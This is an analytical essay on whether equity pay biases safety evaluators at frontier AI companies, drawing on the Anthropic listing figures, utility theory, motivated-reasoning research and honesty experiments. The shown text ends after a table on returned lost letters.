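# Whether Wealth and Commitment to a Mission Protect AI Staff from Bias Caused by Their Company Shares

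## The argument and the people it is about

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, build the most capable AI models. They pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to shares. Some of those staff also judge whether a new model is too dangerous to build or release. If they decide that it is, the company can lose revenue and its lead over competitors, which can lower the value of their shares. They therefore have a conflict of interest, because their private gain could sway a judgement they owe to others.

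Researchers have studied financial conflicts of interest for decades, mostly among doctors and finance workers, and have usually found that people's judgement shifts in favour of their financial interests. When critics apply this research to AI companies, one reply is that AI staff are unusual. Many are already rich, and many took the job because they wanted AI to turn out well for the world, so their shares may sway them less than a drug company's payments sway a doctor. Whether this reply holds depends on two questions that are easy to confuse: whether money changes what people choose, and whether it changes what they believe.

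### How pay in shares creates the conflict

In a short 2024 post, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Adam Scholl wrote that nearly all staff at AI companies receive a substantial part of their pay in equity, including the people who decide whether new models are safe to build and release. That equity will probably lose value if the company stops building and releasing models, so almost everyone responsible for raising the alarm risks losing a huge sum by doing so. Scholl proposed paying risk evaluators in cash instead.

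Suppose an evaluator owns $10 million of the company's shares and sees worrying but ambiguous results in pre-release tests. If the evaluator recommends a long delay and the shares fall by a fifth, the evaluator loses $2 million, even if the model turns out to be safe. If the evaluator approves the release and the model later does harm, other people suffer most of that harm.

Scholl presented cash pay as a basic precaution, worth taking even if it proves easy to make AI systems do what their developers intend. One reader replied that the change looks so easy that watching whether companies make it would be informative. Cash pay would leave some of the conflict in place, because the managers who receive the evaluator's report would still own shares, an evaluator hired years ago would keep the shares already granted, and a cash salary also depends on the employer staying in business. The proposal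 came up again in November 2025, in an exchange about the equity of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was moving to Anthropic.

Three results illustrate the research behind Scholl's worry. DeJong and colleagues, in *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (2016), linked records of drug companies' gifts to about 280,000 American doctors with those doctors' prescriptions. Nearly all the gifts were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting a drug were more likely to prescribe it over its rivals than doctors who had accepted none. The odds were 18% higher for one cholesterol drug and more than twice as high for one antidepressant. The study compared different doctors over the same period, so some of the gap may exist because sales representatives buy meals for doctors who already like the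 drug.

Mitchell and colleagues addressed part of that doubt in a systematic review, *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?* (2021). In 30 of the 36 studies they found, every analysis linked payments to more or costlier prescribing. The other six had mixed results. Nine studies looked at timing and found evidence that the change in prescribing followed the payment, which is harder to explain by companies choosing doctors who already favored the drug.

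The third result comes from finance. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter manages the sale, and it often also employs analysts who advise investors on whether to buy. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) compared "buy" recommendations from these analysts with those from analysts at banks that had not managed the sale. The shares that the underwriters' analysts recommended later performed worse. If these analysts had simply known their clients better than outsiders did, their picks should have performed better.

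### The argument in steps

The reply on behalf of AI staff runs like this:

1. Staff at frontier AI companies are rich, so a further gain or loss means little to them. The name for this state is wealth saturation.
2. They joined mainly to bring about an outcome they believe is good for the world. This is mission motivation.
3. Therefore equity sways them less than industry payments sway clinicians, or than a bank's client relationships sway its analysts.

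Some evidence suggests that companies try to make the second premise true. Fore writes in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate, posting on an anonymous forum, said they had answered honestly that this would not be a happy outcome. The question may screen out people who care only about money, but it may also favor people who can guess the preferred answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly worried about whether the company can keep people who are committed to the mission when the sums are so large. That worry would make little sense if all staff were equally motivated by the mission.

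Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that money sways people in proportion to how much they want it. The meal study fits poorly with this assumption. American physicians earn enough that a $20 lunch is trivial, yet such lunches are associated with a visible difference in prescribing. A defender of the argument can answer that lunches influence physicians in another way, such as through gratitude or the sales talk that comes with the food. But this answer also weakens the comparison in step 3, because if lunches and shares act on people in different ways, immunity to one is poor evidence of immunity to the other.

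A second difficulty is that "sways" can refer to an effect on choices or on beliefs. Suppose an evaluator has tested a model and privately concluded that it is dangerous. Money may still lead the evaluator to soften the report, or to say nothing when colleagues discuss the release date. This is an effect on choice, and the evaluator can notice it. Now suppose the test results are mixed. The evaluator checks the alarming result three times and the reassuring one once, finds a flaw in the alarming one, and concludes in good faith that the model is safe. Here money has affected the evaluator's belief. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true, without noticing the influence of that wish.

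The argument has two conclusions, and one could be right while the other is wrong. Equity might change the choices of rich and committed people less than it would change other people's, and it might also change their beliefs less. The premises support the conclusion about choices more directly, since a person who does not need the money and cares about the outcome can act on a conviction even if it loses them money. For the conclusion about beliefs to hold, the wish itself would have to be weaker in a rich person, because people cannot set aside an influence they have not noticed by remembering that they are rich.

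The right remedy also depends on whether money distorts choices or beliefs. A company can do a good deal by protecting staff who speak up if money distorts only their choices. If it distorts their beliefs, evaluators won't use those protections because they sincerely see nothing to report, so someone with no shares has to make the judgement. Scholl's proposal would help with evaluators in either case, because it removes their stake.

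### What the staff own

Anthropic's Nasdaq listing on 19 November 2026 provided figures for the first premise. The company had about 5,300 employees and sold its shares at $83 each. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* that, at that price, employees held an estimated $232 billion, or roughly $44 million per person, and at least 400 early hires had $100 million or more.

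The total follows almost directly from the company's registration filing. Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, plus other awards worth more than 1.1 billion shares. At a share price of $83, each option was worth about $80. That makes the options worth about $144 billion and the other awards about $91 billion, for a total of about $235 billion, which is close to the published figure.

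A much larger number appeared a few days later, when Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, put the wealth of Anthropic's people at roughly $433 billion. The two figures differ in price and in who counts. The later one uses the first day's closing price of $97.17, which lifts the employees' holdings to a little over $270 billion. It also adds the seven cofounders. Each of them owns between 237 and 241 million shares, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, and together their shares were worth about $163 billion at that close. For a question about ordinary staff, the $232 billion figure is the better guide. (Fore also gave about $350 billion for a share price near $88. The same method yields about $390 billion.)

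Few employees held close to the average of $44 million. Hill, a private-markets investment firm, estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 598 held at least $100 million. If so, about 2,500 people, nearly half the staff, had less than $10 million each, and together they held less than $25 billion, around a tenth of the total. The median employee had slightly more than $10 million, at most a quarter of the average.

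Most of the people in the lower half are probably recent hires. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at more than $1 trillion after the listing, so a grant from early 2025 has multiplied in value, while one from the autumn of 2026 has barely changed in value. The low average exercise price of the options also suggests this, since companies normally set that price at what a share is worth on the day of the grant. New staff have also had less time to vest, meaning to work long enough for granted shares to become their own. Hill estimates that nearly all Anthropic employees became millionaires on paper. A million dollars is a lot of money by ordinary standards, but it is much less clear that more would make no difference to someone living in San Francisco with $2 million in shares.

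Staff also cannot sell most of their shares during the lock-up, a period after a listing when sales by insiders are restricted. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% on the first trading day, and another 35% becomes available after the company reports its 2026 results. The 10% limit applies to the combined holdings of a group that also includes former employees, consultants and directors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). A tenth of the average employee's holding is worth $4.4 million before tax, and a tenth of the median holding is worth about $1 million. More locked-up shares become available on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and others after each earnings report over the next year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), though these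 may belong to outside investors as well as staff.

OpenAI has delayed its planned stock market listing until the first half of 2027 while it raises money at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Its staff have still cashed out a good deal of equity. In October 2025, about 600 of them sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). About 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the rest averaged about $8.3 million. Only people who had held their shares for two years could take part, which again excluded newer staff. In August 2026, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more from current and former employees, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

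### Outside wealth

The first premise suggests a person with a fortune elsewhere who wouldn't worry if the employer's shares fell. That picture depends on outside wealth, meaning what a person owns apart from the employer's shares. Suppose two people each have $10.5 million. One has $10 million in a broad investment fund and $500,000 in company shares, and the other has the reverse. If the company's shares halve, the first person loses about 2% of everything they own and the second loses almost half. Both are equally rich when they judge the model, but only the first holds most of that wealth in assets whose value doesn't depend on the judgement.

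Most Anthropic employees are probably closer to the second person. The share price fell from $97.17 at the close on 19 November to $88.30 at the close on 20 November, and the average employee's holding lost nearly $5 million. Some staff do have money elsewhere. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion between them by June 2026, and Anthropic advertises base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for some senior engineers. But when Anthropic arranged a share sale for its staff early in 2026, many kept their shares, the news site SightsIn Plus reported, and investors who had lined up as much as $6 billion could not spend it all. OpenAI's staff also sold less in October 2025 than the $10 billion or more that the company allowed, according to Fortune (2025).

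The cofounders fit the premise better. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that each sold about $280 million of shares in the listing, which gave each of them more wealth outside the company than almost anyone could spend. Each also kept about $20 billion in the company, and all seven have promised to give away most of their equity.

How much this weakens the argument depends on how far the shares would fall. Delaying a release by a few weeks might lower the price by 5%. An employee with $44 million in shares would still have about $42 million, and plausibly would care little about the loss. A decision to stop building frontier models could lower the price by 90%, leaving the same employee with $4.4 million and a colleague in the middle of the ranking with $1 million. The argument relies on employees' wealth to make losses unimportant to them, but a fall that large would remove most of that wealth.

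## What economic and psychological theory predicts

Economists call the benefit a person gets from one more dollar marginal utility. It falls as people get richer. The argument that wealth protects AI staff from bias depends on marginal utility falling fast, because otherwise losing $10 million would still hurt someone with $44 million.

### How fast the value of a dollar falls

The standard formula, called constant relative risk aversion, gives the utility u of a person with wealth w:

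u(w) = (w^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or u(w) = log w when γ = 1

The number γ is the person's relative risk aversion. It has that name because someone whose extra dollars quickly lose value benefits little from winning a gamble but is hurt a lot by losing it. Marginal utility under this formula is 1/w^γ. At γ = 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. At γ = 1, someone ten times as rich gets a tenth as much from it, and at γ = 2, a hundredth.

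At γ = 1, the utility a person loses depends only on the percentage of their wealth they lose. An employee who loses 23% of $44 million loses as much utility as a nurse who loses 23% of $44,000 in savings. Wealth therefore doesn't protect people who own mostly company shares, because their losses grow in proportion to their wealth. It protects them only if γ is above 1. At γ = 1.26, the employee would lose about a sixth as much utility as the nurse, and at γ = 2, a thousandth as much.

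One way to estimate γ is to compare how happy people say they are with their household incomes. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) did this for people aged 30 to 55, using six surveys that together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, and adjusted for factors such as age, education and marriage. The best-fitting γ ranged from 1.19 to 1.34 across the surveys, with a combined estimate of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37). People might bunch their answers near the top of a happiness scale, which would make γ look too high, but correcting for this lowered the estimate only to 1.24.

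These surveys contain few rich people, and Layard and colleagues also left out the top and bottom 5% of incomes. In the American survey they used, only about 13% of respondents had household incomes above $110,000, and in the German one fewer than 1% had incomes above $120,000 (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018, *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*). The 1.26 figure therefore describes ordinary earners, so applying it to someone with $44 million is an extrapolation.

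Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, inferred γ from how much people work. In the simplest case, a 1% raise also makes the worker 1% richer, which lowers the value of each dollar by γ percent, so the reward for an extra hour changes by 1 − γ percent. If γ were 3, people would cut their hours sharply whenever wages rose, but they don't. Chetty applied a fuller version of this reasoning to 33 sets of published estimates and got an average γ of 0.71, with a range from 0.15 to 1.78. The average rose to 0.97 after he allowed for the possibility that people get more out of spending when they work more. A γ much above 2 would require larger cuts in work than any of the 33 sets show.

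Other methods give very different estimates of γ. Layard and colleagues mention a study of game shows that put it close to zero, a study of insurance purchases that put it above 10, and the historical returns on shares, which would require a γ of about 30. One explanation for the high values is that people have commitments, such as a mortgage, that they cannot easily change. When their income drops a little, they have to take the whole cut out of their other spending, so a moderate loss hurts more than the general curve implies. Chetty's *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* (2004) estimated that γ for moderate changes is about ten times γ for large ones. The lower γ is the right one for comparing people with $2 million and $44 million, because the difference in their wealth is so large. A range of 1 to 2 seems reasonable, although none of these estimates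 comes from people with tens of millions of dollars. The higher γ suggests that an employee who has just taken out a large mortgage, relying on their shares, would find even a modest fall in the share price painful.

### Whether more money ever stops mattering

In the formula, utility keeps rising however rich a person becomes, whereas strict saturation would mean that it stops rising. A 2010 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness levelled off at an income of about $60,000 to $90,000 a year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). Matthew Killingsworth, a happiness researcher at the Wharton School, disputes that such a plateau exists.

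In 2024 Killingsworth compared more than 33,000 working Americans with two rich groups from earlier studies, millionaires in several countries and people on the *Forbes* list of the richest Americans. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* reports that people on low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7, while the rich groups averaged close to 6. The gap between the rich and people earning $70,000 to $80,000 was nearly three times the gap between those middle earners and people on low incomes. Killingsworth cautions that the comparison does not prove money caused the difference.

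Killingsworth's data on millionaires came from research by Donnelly and colleagues. In a survey of 2,129 people with at least $1.5 million, average satisfaction ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 out of 7 across four bands of wealth. People with $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied than people with $1.5 million to $2.9 million.

In the surveys that Layard and colleagues used, a fivefold rise in income went with about one extra point of happiness on a scale from 0 to 10, equivalent to 0.6 of a point on Donnelly's scale. Millionaires in Donnelly's top band were at least five times as rich as those in the bottom band, but were at most 0.18 of a point happier. The gap may be small partly because people who already average nearly 6 out of 7 have little room to go higher. Even so, this rough comparison suggests that γ is higher among the rich than among ordinary earners.

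However, bias depends more on how much people want money than on how much they enjoy it. An employee may pursue another $10 million even if it will not make them happier. Donnelly and colleagues asked a second sample of 2,026 millionaires how much more wealth would raise their happiness by one point out of ten. The most common answer, from 37%, was that no increase would. Another 22% said they would need to double their wealth, and 18% said they would need 50% more. Answers were similar at every level of wealth, including above $10 million. If people want the same percentage increase however rich they are, their desire for money follows the curve for γ = 1. The most common answer is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the person had enough or that no realistic sum would help.

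Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would have in their absolutely ideal life. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. By that standard, at least half of Anthropic's staff already have enough on paper. But between 8% and 39% of people in each country wanted as much as they could get, and this minority tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. Many people at AI companies are young and live in San Francisco, so the share with unlimited wants could be higher there than in the general population. Most people who named a limit had never had close to that much money, so they may not know how they would feel if they had $10 million and a chance of $20 million.

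### A $10 million loss and a $20 meal

The formula can be used to compare an AI employee with a physician. Suppose the employee has $40 million in company shares and $4 million in other wealth, and a decision to hold back a model cuts the share price by a quarter. The employee's wealth falls from $44 million to $34 million. Suppose the physician is worth $2 million and accepts a $20 meal from a drug company, the kind of gift that DeJong and colleagues linked to prescribing.

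In dollars, the employee's loss is 500,000 times the physician's gain. In utility at γ = 1, the employee loses log 44 − log 34, or 0.258, and the physician gains log 2,000,020 − log 2,000,000, or 0.00001, so the loss is about 26,000 times the gain. The table shows the same calculation for higher values of γ. Its last column multiplies the employee's loss by 1 in 1,000, an illustrative chance that one employee changes the company's decision.

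| γ | Employee's loss as a multiple of the physician's gain | After multiplying by 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,000 | 26 |
| 1.26 | 12,000 | 12 |
| 2 | 1,300 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 70 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |

Even at γ = 1, saturation shrinks the multiple from 500,000 to about 25,000. But the employee's loss stays larger than the physician's gain until γ reaches about 4.4, more than twice the highest value in Chetty's 33 sets of estimates. If the employee could settle the matter alone, wealth would still leave the incentive far larger than a free lunch.

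Most employees can't decide alone whether a release goes ahead, and this protects them more than their wealth does. An engineer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping the release gives up $10,000 on average by objecting. The engineer loses as much utility as the physician gets from 26 meals at γ = 1, or from about one meal at γ = 2. This incentive is small but not obviously harmless, since single meals are associated with visible differences in prescribing. For a senior evaluator whose report has a 1 in 10 chance of stopping the release, the loss is equivalent to about 2,600 meals at γ = 1 and 130 at γ = 2, so this protection is much weaker for the people whose judgement counts most.

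The comparison leaves out several things:

- The physician gets the meal whatever they prescribe, so the $20 does not pay for a decision, and the formula does not cover gratitude or persuasion.
- Releasing a dangerous model can also lower the share price, perhaps by more than a delay would. An employee who thinks this likely has a financial reason for caution.
- An objection that succeeds costs colleagues money too, and someone who objects may lose friends or a promotion. An employee who cares nothing for money may still care about that.
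- The table gives only the size of the temptation. Whether the employee gives in also depends on how much harm they expect from the model and how much they mind causing it.

### Why companies give rich people larger stakes

Researchers who study executive pay have long worked on a version of this problem. A board gives its chief executive shares so that the executive will work to raise their price. A given number of shares is a weaker incentive for an executive who is already rich, so the board has to provide more of them. Under the formula, the stake must grow in proportion to w^γ to keep the incentive constant. An executive who is ten times as rich needs ten times the stake at γ = 1 and a hundred times at γ = 2. In a 2010 paper on whether governments should regulate pay in finance, Core and Guay also argued that wealthy executives need larger equity holdings.

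Large stakes also cost a company less when the executive is rich. Shares are a risky form of pay, and people want compensation for bearing risk. A $1 million swing matters far less to someone with $200 million than to someone with $2 million, so the richer executive asks for less compensation. Becker (2006), in *Wealth and Executive Compensation*, found that Swedish chief executives with more wealth outside the company had stronger incentives. The evidence was not strong, because the results were significant only at the 10% level and, when Becker used wealth from earlier years, typically from before the executive was hired, the pattern held for only one of two measures of incentives.

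How large a stake looks also depends on whether it is compared with the whole company or with the owner's wealth. *CEO Personal Wealth, Equity Incentives and Firm Performance* (Elsilä, Kallunki and colleagues, 2009) reports that the median Swedish chief executive in its data owned 0.2% of the company, but that chief executives' holdings made up 58% of their net wealth on average. The study also found that companies were more profitable in the following year when a larger part of the chief executive's wealth was in the company.

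Pay theory treats this incentive as useful because it makes executives work harder for shareholders, but it also gives a safety evaluator a reason to approve the release. An AI company doesn't have to work out how much more equity its rich employees need to maintain the incentive. When the share price rises tenfold, an old grant makes its owner rich and puts ten times as much at risk. The staff whom saturation should protect best therefore usually have the most to lose.

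### Money the owner plans to give away

The calculations so far apply to people who want money for themselves. Some AI staff plan to donate most of their money, and Anthropic's cofounders have promised to. Extra money stays about as useful to these donors as they get richer, because a charity that buys malaria nets can buy about as many with a donor's fortieth million dollars as with the first.

A person who values every donated dollar equally will keep money until another kept dollar would be worth no more to them than a donated one, and give away the rest. Beyond that point, gains and losses change only how much they donate, so the value they place on an extra dollar no longer falls as they get richer.

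Suppose the employee with $44 million intends to keep $4 million and donate the rest. A $10 million loss then comes entirely out of the donations. At γ = 1, it reduces the employee's utility by 2.5 units, nearly ten times the reduction if they meant to keep everything and 250,000 times the physician's gain from the meal. At γ = 2, the multiple of the physician's gain is still 125,000, compared with 1,300 for the employee who keeps the money. Even if the donor has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the decision, the expected utility at stake equals the physician's gain from 125 to 250 meals.

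Wealth and commitment to a mission can work against each other as protections against bias. A rich person who is selfish may stop caring about more money, but one who is committed to a cause can always find a use for it. If thousands of colleagues give to the same few organisations, however, those organisations may run out of good ways to spend the money, and each further dollar would then do somewhat less good.

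A donor also cares about the harm that a dangerous model could do. If the danger is clear and serious, $10 million of grants will not outweigh it, and commitment to the mission should make the donor more willing to object. When the evidence is mixed, though, the planned donations give the donor a respectable reason to hope that the model is safe, and people find a wish to fund medical research harder to notice and resist than a wish for a second house.

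### Losses, fairness and rank

The formula assumes that people care about how much they own. According to prospect theory, developed by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people care about gains and losses measured from a reference point, often their current position, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size, a pattern called loss aversion. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman estimated from the choices of 25 graduate students that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains, and that the weight of a gain or loss grows a little more slowly than its size.

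Prospect theory's formula for how people value gains and losses does not include their total wealth. Under the 1992 estimates, a $10 million loss weighs about 230,000 times as much as a $20 gain, however rich the person is. That figure is unreliable because the estimates come from students choosing between hypothetical gambles for much smaller sums. But if people do value gains and losses this way, being rich does little to make a loss feel smaller.

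The effect of loss aversion depends heavily on the price employees use as a reference point. Those who compare the share price with the $97 it reached on the first day of trading will feel a fall to $73 as a loss. Those who compare it with the $3 or so their options let them pay may still see a large gain, and loss aversion would hardly affect them.

People can also care about pay as a sign of how others value them. In *CEO Compensation*, Edmans, Gosling and Jenter surveyed company directors and investors, who said that pay matters to chief executives for more than what it can buy. The respondents ranked reputation and the motivation that comes from the work itself above incentive pay. These are the views of people who set pay or vote on it, and executives might answer differently.

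Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2024) modeled the same idea in *A Theory of Fair CEO Pay*. The executive in their model believes a certain share of the company's output is fair pay, and suffers more the further pay falls below it. The fair amount rises with output, so the executive can feel underpaid at any level of wealth.

This model implies that if a delayed release lowers the share price, the amount AI staff consider fair falls along with their actual pay, so they need not feel cheated. But a safety evaluator who receives only cash, as Adam Scholl proposed, would watch colleagues become rich and might feel unfairly treated. A company that did this might need to pay evaluators a lot of cash to keep them.

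A fall in the share price lowers an employee's financial rank relative to friends at a rival company, though not among colleagues. Employees also get status from sources other than wealth, such as having built the most capable model in the world. An evaluator who blocks a release puts this status at risk too, and wealth does not replace it.

### How beliefs shift without a calculation

Some psychologists think that beliefs can shift without a person weighing what they stand to gain or lose. Ziva Kunda set out the best-known account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). In Kunda's view, people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They search their memory for supporting facts and pick rules of inference that favour the conclusion, but they accept it only if they can build a case that would convince a neutral observer.

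This process needs only a mild preference. Even an evaluator who would slightly prefer the model to be safe will often find real flaws in an alarming test, because most tests of AI models have some. Being rich would protect the evaluator only if it removed the preference altogether. Clear evidence limits the process, because nobody can make a respectable case that a model is harmless if it has plainly helped a tester to build a weapon. Such a case is much easier to make when the results are ambiguous.

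In *Mindful Economics* (2016), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole treat beliefs as something like possessions that people want to protect. A belief can comfort someone or help them keep working, and people hold on to it by ignoring, forgetting or explaining away bad news. As a result, they make worse decisions. Unlike Kunda's account, this one involves a trade-off, although the person need not be aware of making it. The size of the stake therefore matters, because an employee with $40 million in shares gets more comfort from believing that the company's models are safe than one with $40,000 does. The difference shrinks if γ is high.

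In this kind of model, having little influence makes the bias worse. An employee with a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the decision has little to gain by objecting. A mistaken belief also does them almost no harm, since the company will nearly always do the same thing whatever they believe, and they still get the full comfort of believing it. The 1 in 1,000 chance cut the incentive on choices from 26,000 meals to 26, but it doesn't reduce the incentive on beliefs. If thousands of employees each hold a comforting belief like this, the company can end up with a badly mistaken view of its own models.

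Bénabou showed in *Groupthink* (2013) how denial can spread. When other people's denial makes a bad outcome more likely, the truth becomes more painful to face, so each person has a stronger reason to deny it too. Employees whose savings depend on the same share price are in this position.

Commitment to a mission gives people another belief to protect, namely that their work does good. Someone who turned down other careers to make AI safe has a lot to lose by concluding that their own company's model is dangerous, even if they own no shares. Kunda's account and Bénabou and Tirole's both allow for this, but they differ over whether a larger reward produces a larger bias. Experimenters have tested that question by varying the amount of money at stake.

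## Experiments on the size of the reward and the wealth of the person

If bias grows with the reward, an employee with $40 million in shares should be more biased than a colleague with $40,000. Most experiments that vary the reward measure lying, which is easier to count than biased belief. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die privately, reports the number, and earns more for a higher one. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, but honest reports from a large group would average about 3.5, so a clearly higher average means some people lied.

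Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this general kind and found that participants gave up, on average, about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. The size of the payment made hardly any difference, although the largest payments, around $50, were about 500 times the smallest.

Both sides of the argument about AI staff can use this result. A defender can say that $10 million need not corrupt anyone much more than $10 does, so very large holdings are no reason to expect very large bias. A temptation worth 26,000 drug-company meals may have far less than 26,000 times the effect of one meal. A critic can answer that if $1 has about as much effect as $50, making a sum feel smaller does little to reduce bias. The link between cheap meals and doctors' prescriptions fits the critic's argument.

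### When larger rewards matter

Larger rewards increase lying in some settings. In *Incentives and Cheating*, Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) tested whether people hold back from lying because they fear being exposed as liars. They compared the usual task with a "mind game", in which participants think of a number, see the result of a roll, and say whether the two match. Nobody can catch a lie in this game because only the participant knows the number. Raising the reward had no clear effect on lying in the usual task, but it increased lying in the mind game.

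An evaluator deciding how seriously to take an odd test result is more like a participant in the mind game, because colleagues can rerun the test and read the report, but they can't observe how worried the evaluator was before writing it.

The link between reward size and lying also depends on the audience. *The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of 565 experiments with 44,050 choices, includes games in which one player sends a message to another, who decides whether to act on it. Larger rewards went with more lying in these games but not in tasks such as die rolls. The difference is hard to interpret because a lie in a message game also changes the players' relative earnings, which they may care about. Still, a safety evaluator writes for managers who rely on the report, so message games are probably the better model.

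In one field experiment, more money made people more honest. Researchers handed in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. According to Silicon Canals, 40% of recipients contacted the owner when the wallet held no money, and 51% did when it held a modest amount, plausibly because keeping a wallet with cash in it feels like theft rather than mere laziness. An employee with $40 million in shares and clear evidence of danger might react similarly, because it would be hard to stay silent for that much money and still feel like a decent person. This reaction is less likely when the evidence is ambiguous, because approving a release then doesn't feel like theft.

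All of these rewards are far smaller than the sums at AI companies. A $50 reward is 500 times as large as a ten-cent one, but $10 million is 200,000 times as large as $50. People could easily lie no more for $50 than for ten cents and still lie more for $10 million.

### Advisers who convince themselves

A participant who rolls a two and reports a six knows that the report is false. Lying experiments therefore test what people choose to report, and researchers need a different design to find out whether money changes what people believe.

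*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned about the commission before they studied the investments, and others learned about it only after they had studied them and formed a view. Those who knew about the commission first more often recommended the investment that paid it. Both groups could earn the same money by giving the same advice, so greed alone doesn't explain the difference. The advisers who knew first could talk themselves into the profitable view while forming it, whereas the others had to go against a judgement they had already made.

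AI staff are nearly always in the first group's position, because they learn about their shares when they accept the job. A company could put evaluators in the second group's position only by not telling them whose model they were testing, which would be difficult with its own newest model.

A related experiment in *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (Chen and Gesche, 2016) followed advisers after the reward had been removed. The advisers recommended one of three gambles, A, B or C, to a client who didn't know the odds. A was so risky that only someone who enjoys risk should prefer it. One group got a small bonus for recommending A, and a control group got none. More than half of the advisers with the bonus recommended A, while almost nobody in the control group did.

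The advisers then picked a gamble for themselves, with no bonus for any choice. Slightly under 10% of the control group picked A. Advisers who had earlier been offered the bonus were almost three times as likely to pick it. All the advisers then advised a second client, again without a bonus. The bonus group recommended A 30% of the time, and the control group almost never did. In the working paper *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, Chen and Gesche report that the bonus group chose or recommended the risky gamble up to six times as often as the control group.

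Chen and Gesche explain this by self-image. An adviser who recommends A for the bonus and then drops it when the bonus ends has more or less admitted to being corruptible. To avoid that, some advisers come to think that A was a good gamble all along. The best evidence for this is the choices advisers made for themselves, because an adviser who still thought A was a bad gamble had no financial reason to take it. Habit could explain part of the effect, though, since someone who has just spent several minutes justifying A may stick with it.

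The result has an awkward implication for people who formed their views before they became rich. Suppose an engineer joined an AI company in 2022 with student debt and a large grant of options. The options could have changed the engineer's life, which made it tempting to conclude that the company's approach to safety was sound. By late 2026 the engineer has $40 million and perhaps no longer needs the money. But the engineer still has the view, and giving it up would mean asking uncomfortable questions about why they held it. If bias persists in this way, it depends on how much the engineer wanted money when the view formed, and becoming rich later doesn't remove it.

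By the same reasoning, Adam Scholl's proposal to switch to cash pay should work better for new evaluators than for long-serving staff who trade their shares for cash, because the long-serving staff may keep the conclusions they reached as shareholders.

The persistence of earlier views could also protect some people. A researcher who spent years arguing that advanced AI was dangerous, before owning any shares in an AI company, has a self-image tied to that argument and may hold on to it after joining one. The bias in the experiment also weakened when the bonus was removed, and at least two-fifths of the extra recommendations for A disappeared immediately. But the experiment involved a small bonus and a few decisions close together, so it cannot show whether such a bias fades or hardens over several years.

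### Letters delivered to the wrong house

Experiments that vary the reward usually leave out differences in wealth, and few rich people sign up for experiments that pay a few dollars. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) avoided this problem in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment* by studying people who didn't know they were taking part. In a medium-sized Dutch city, they picked 180 homes in expensive streets and 180 cheap rented homes, mostly social housing. The rich households had about €2.5 million on average and the poor ones about €27,000.

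Someone in a postal uniform put an envelope in each mailbox, addressed to a man named Joost who lived elsewhere. Through the semi-transparent paper, the household could see a card from Joost's grandfather and some money. Half the envelopes held a €5 or €20 banknote, and the rest held a bank-transfer card for the same amount, which only Joost could use. A household that kept the banknote gained the money, but one that kept the transfer card only saved the few minutes it would have taken to post the letter.

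| Contents of the envelope | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| Banknote | 77% | 28% |
| Both together | 81% | 38% |

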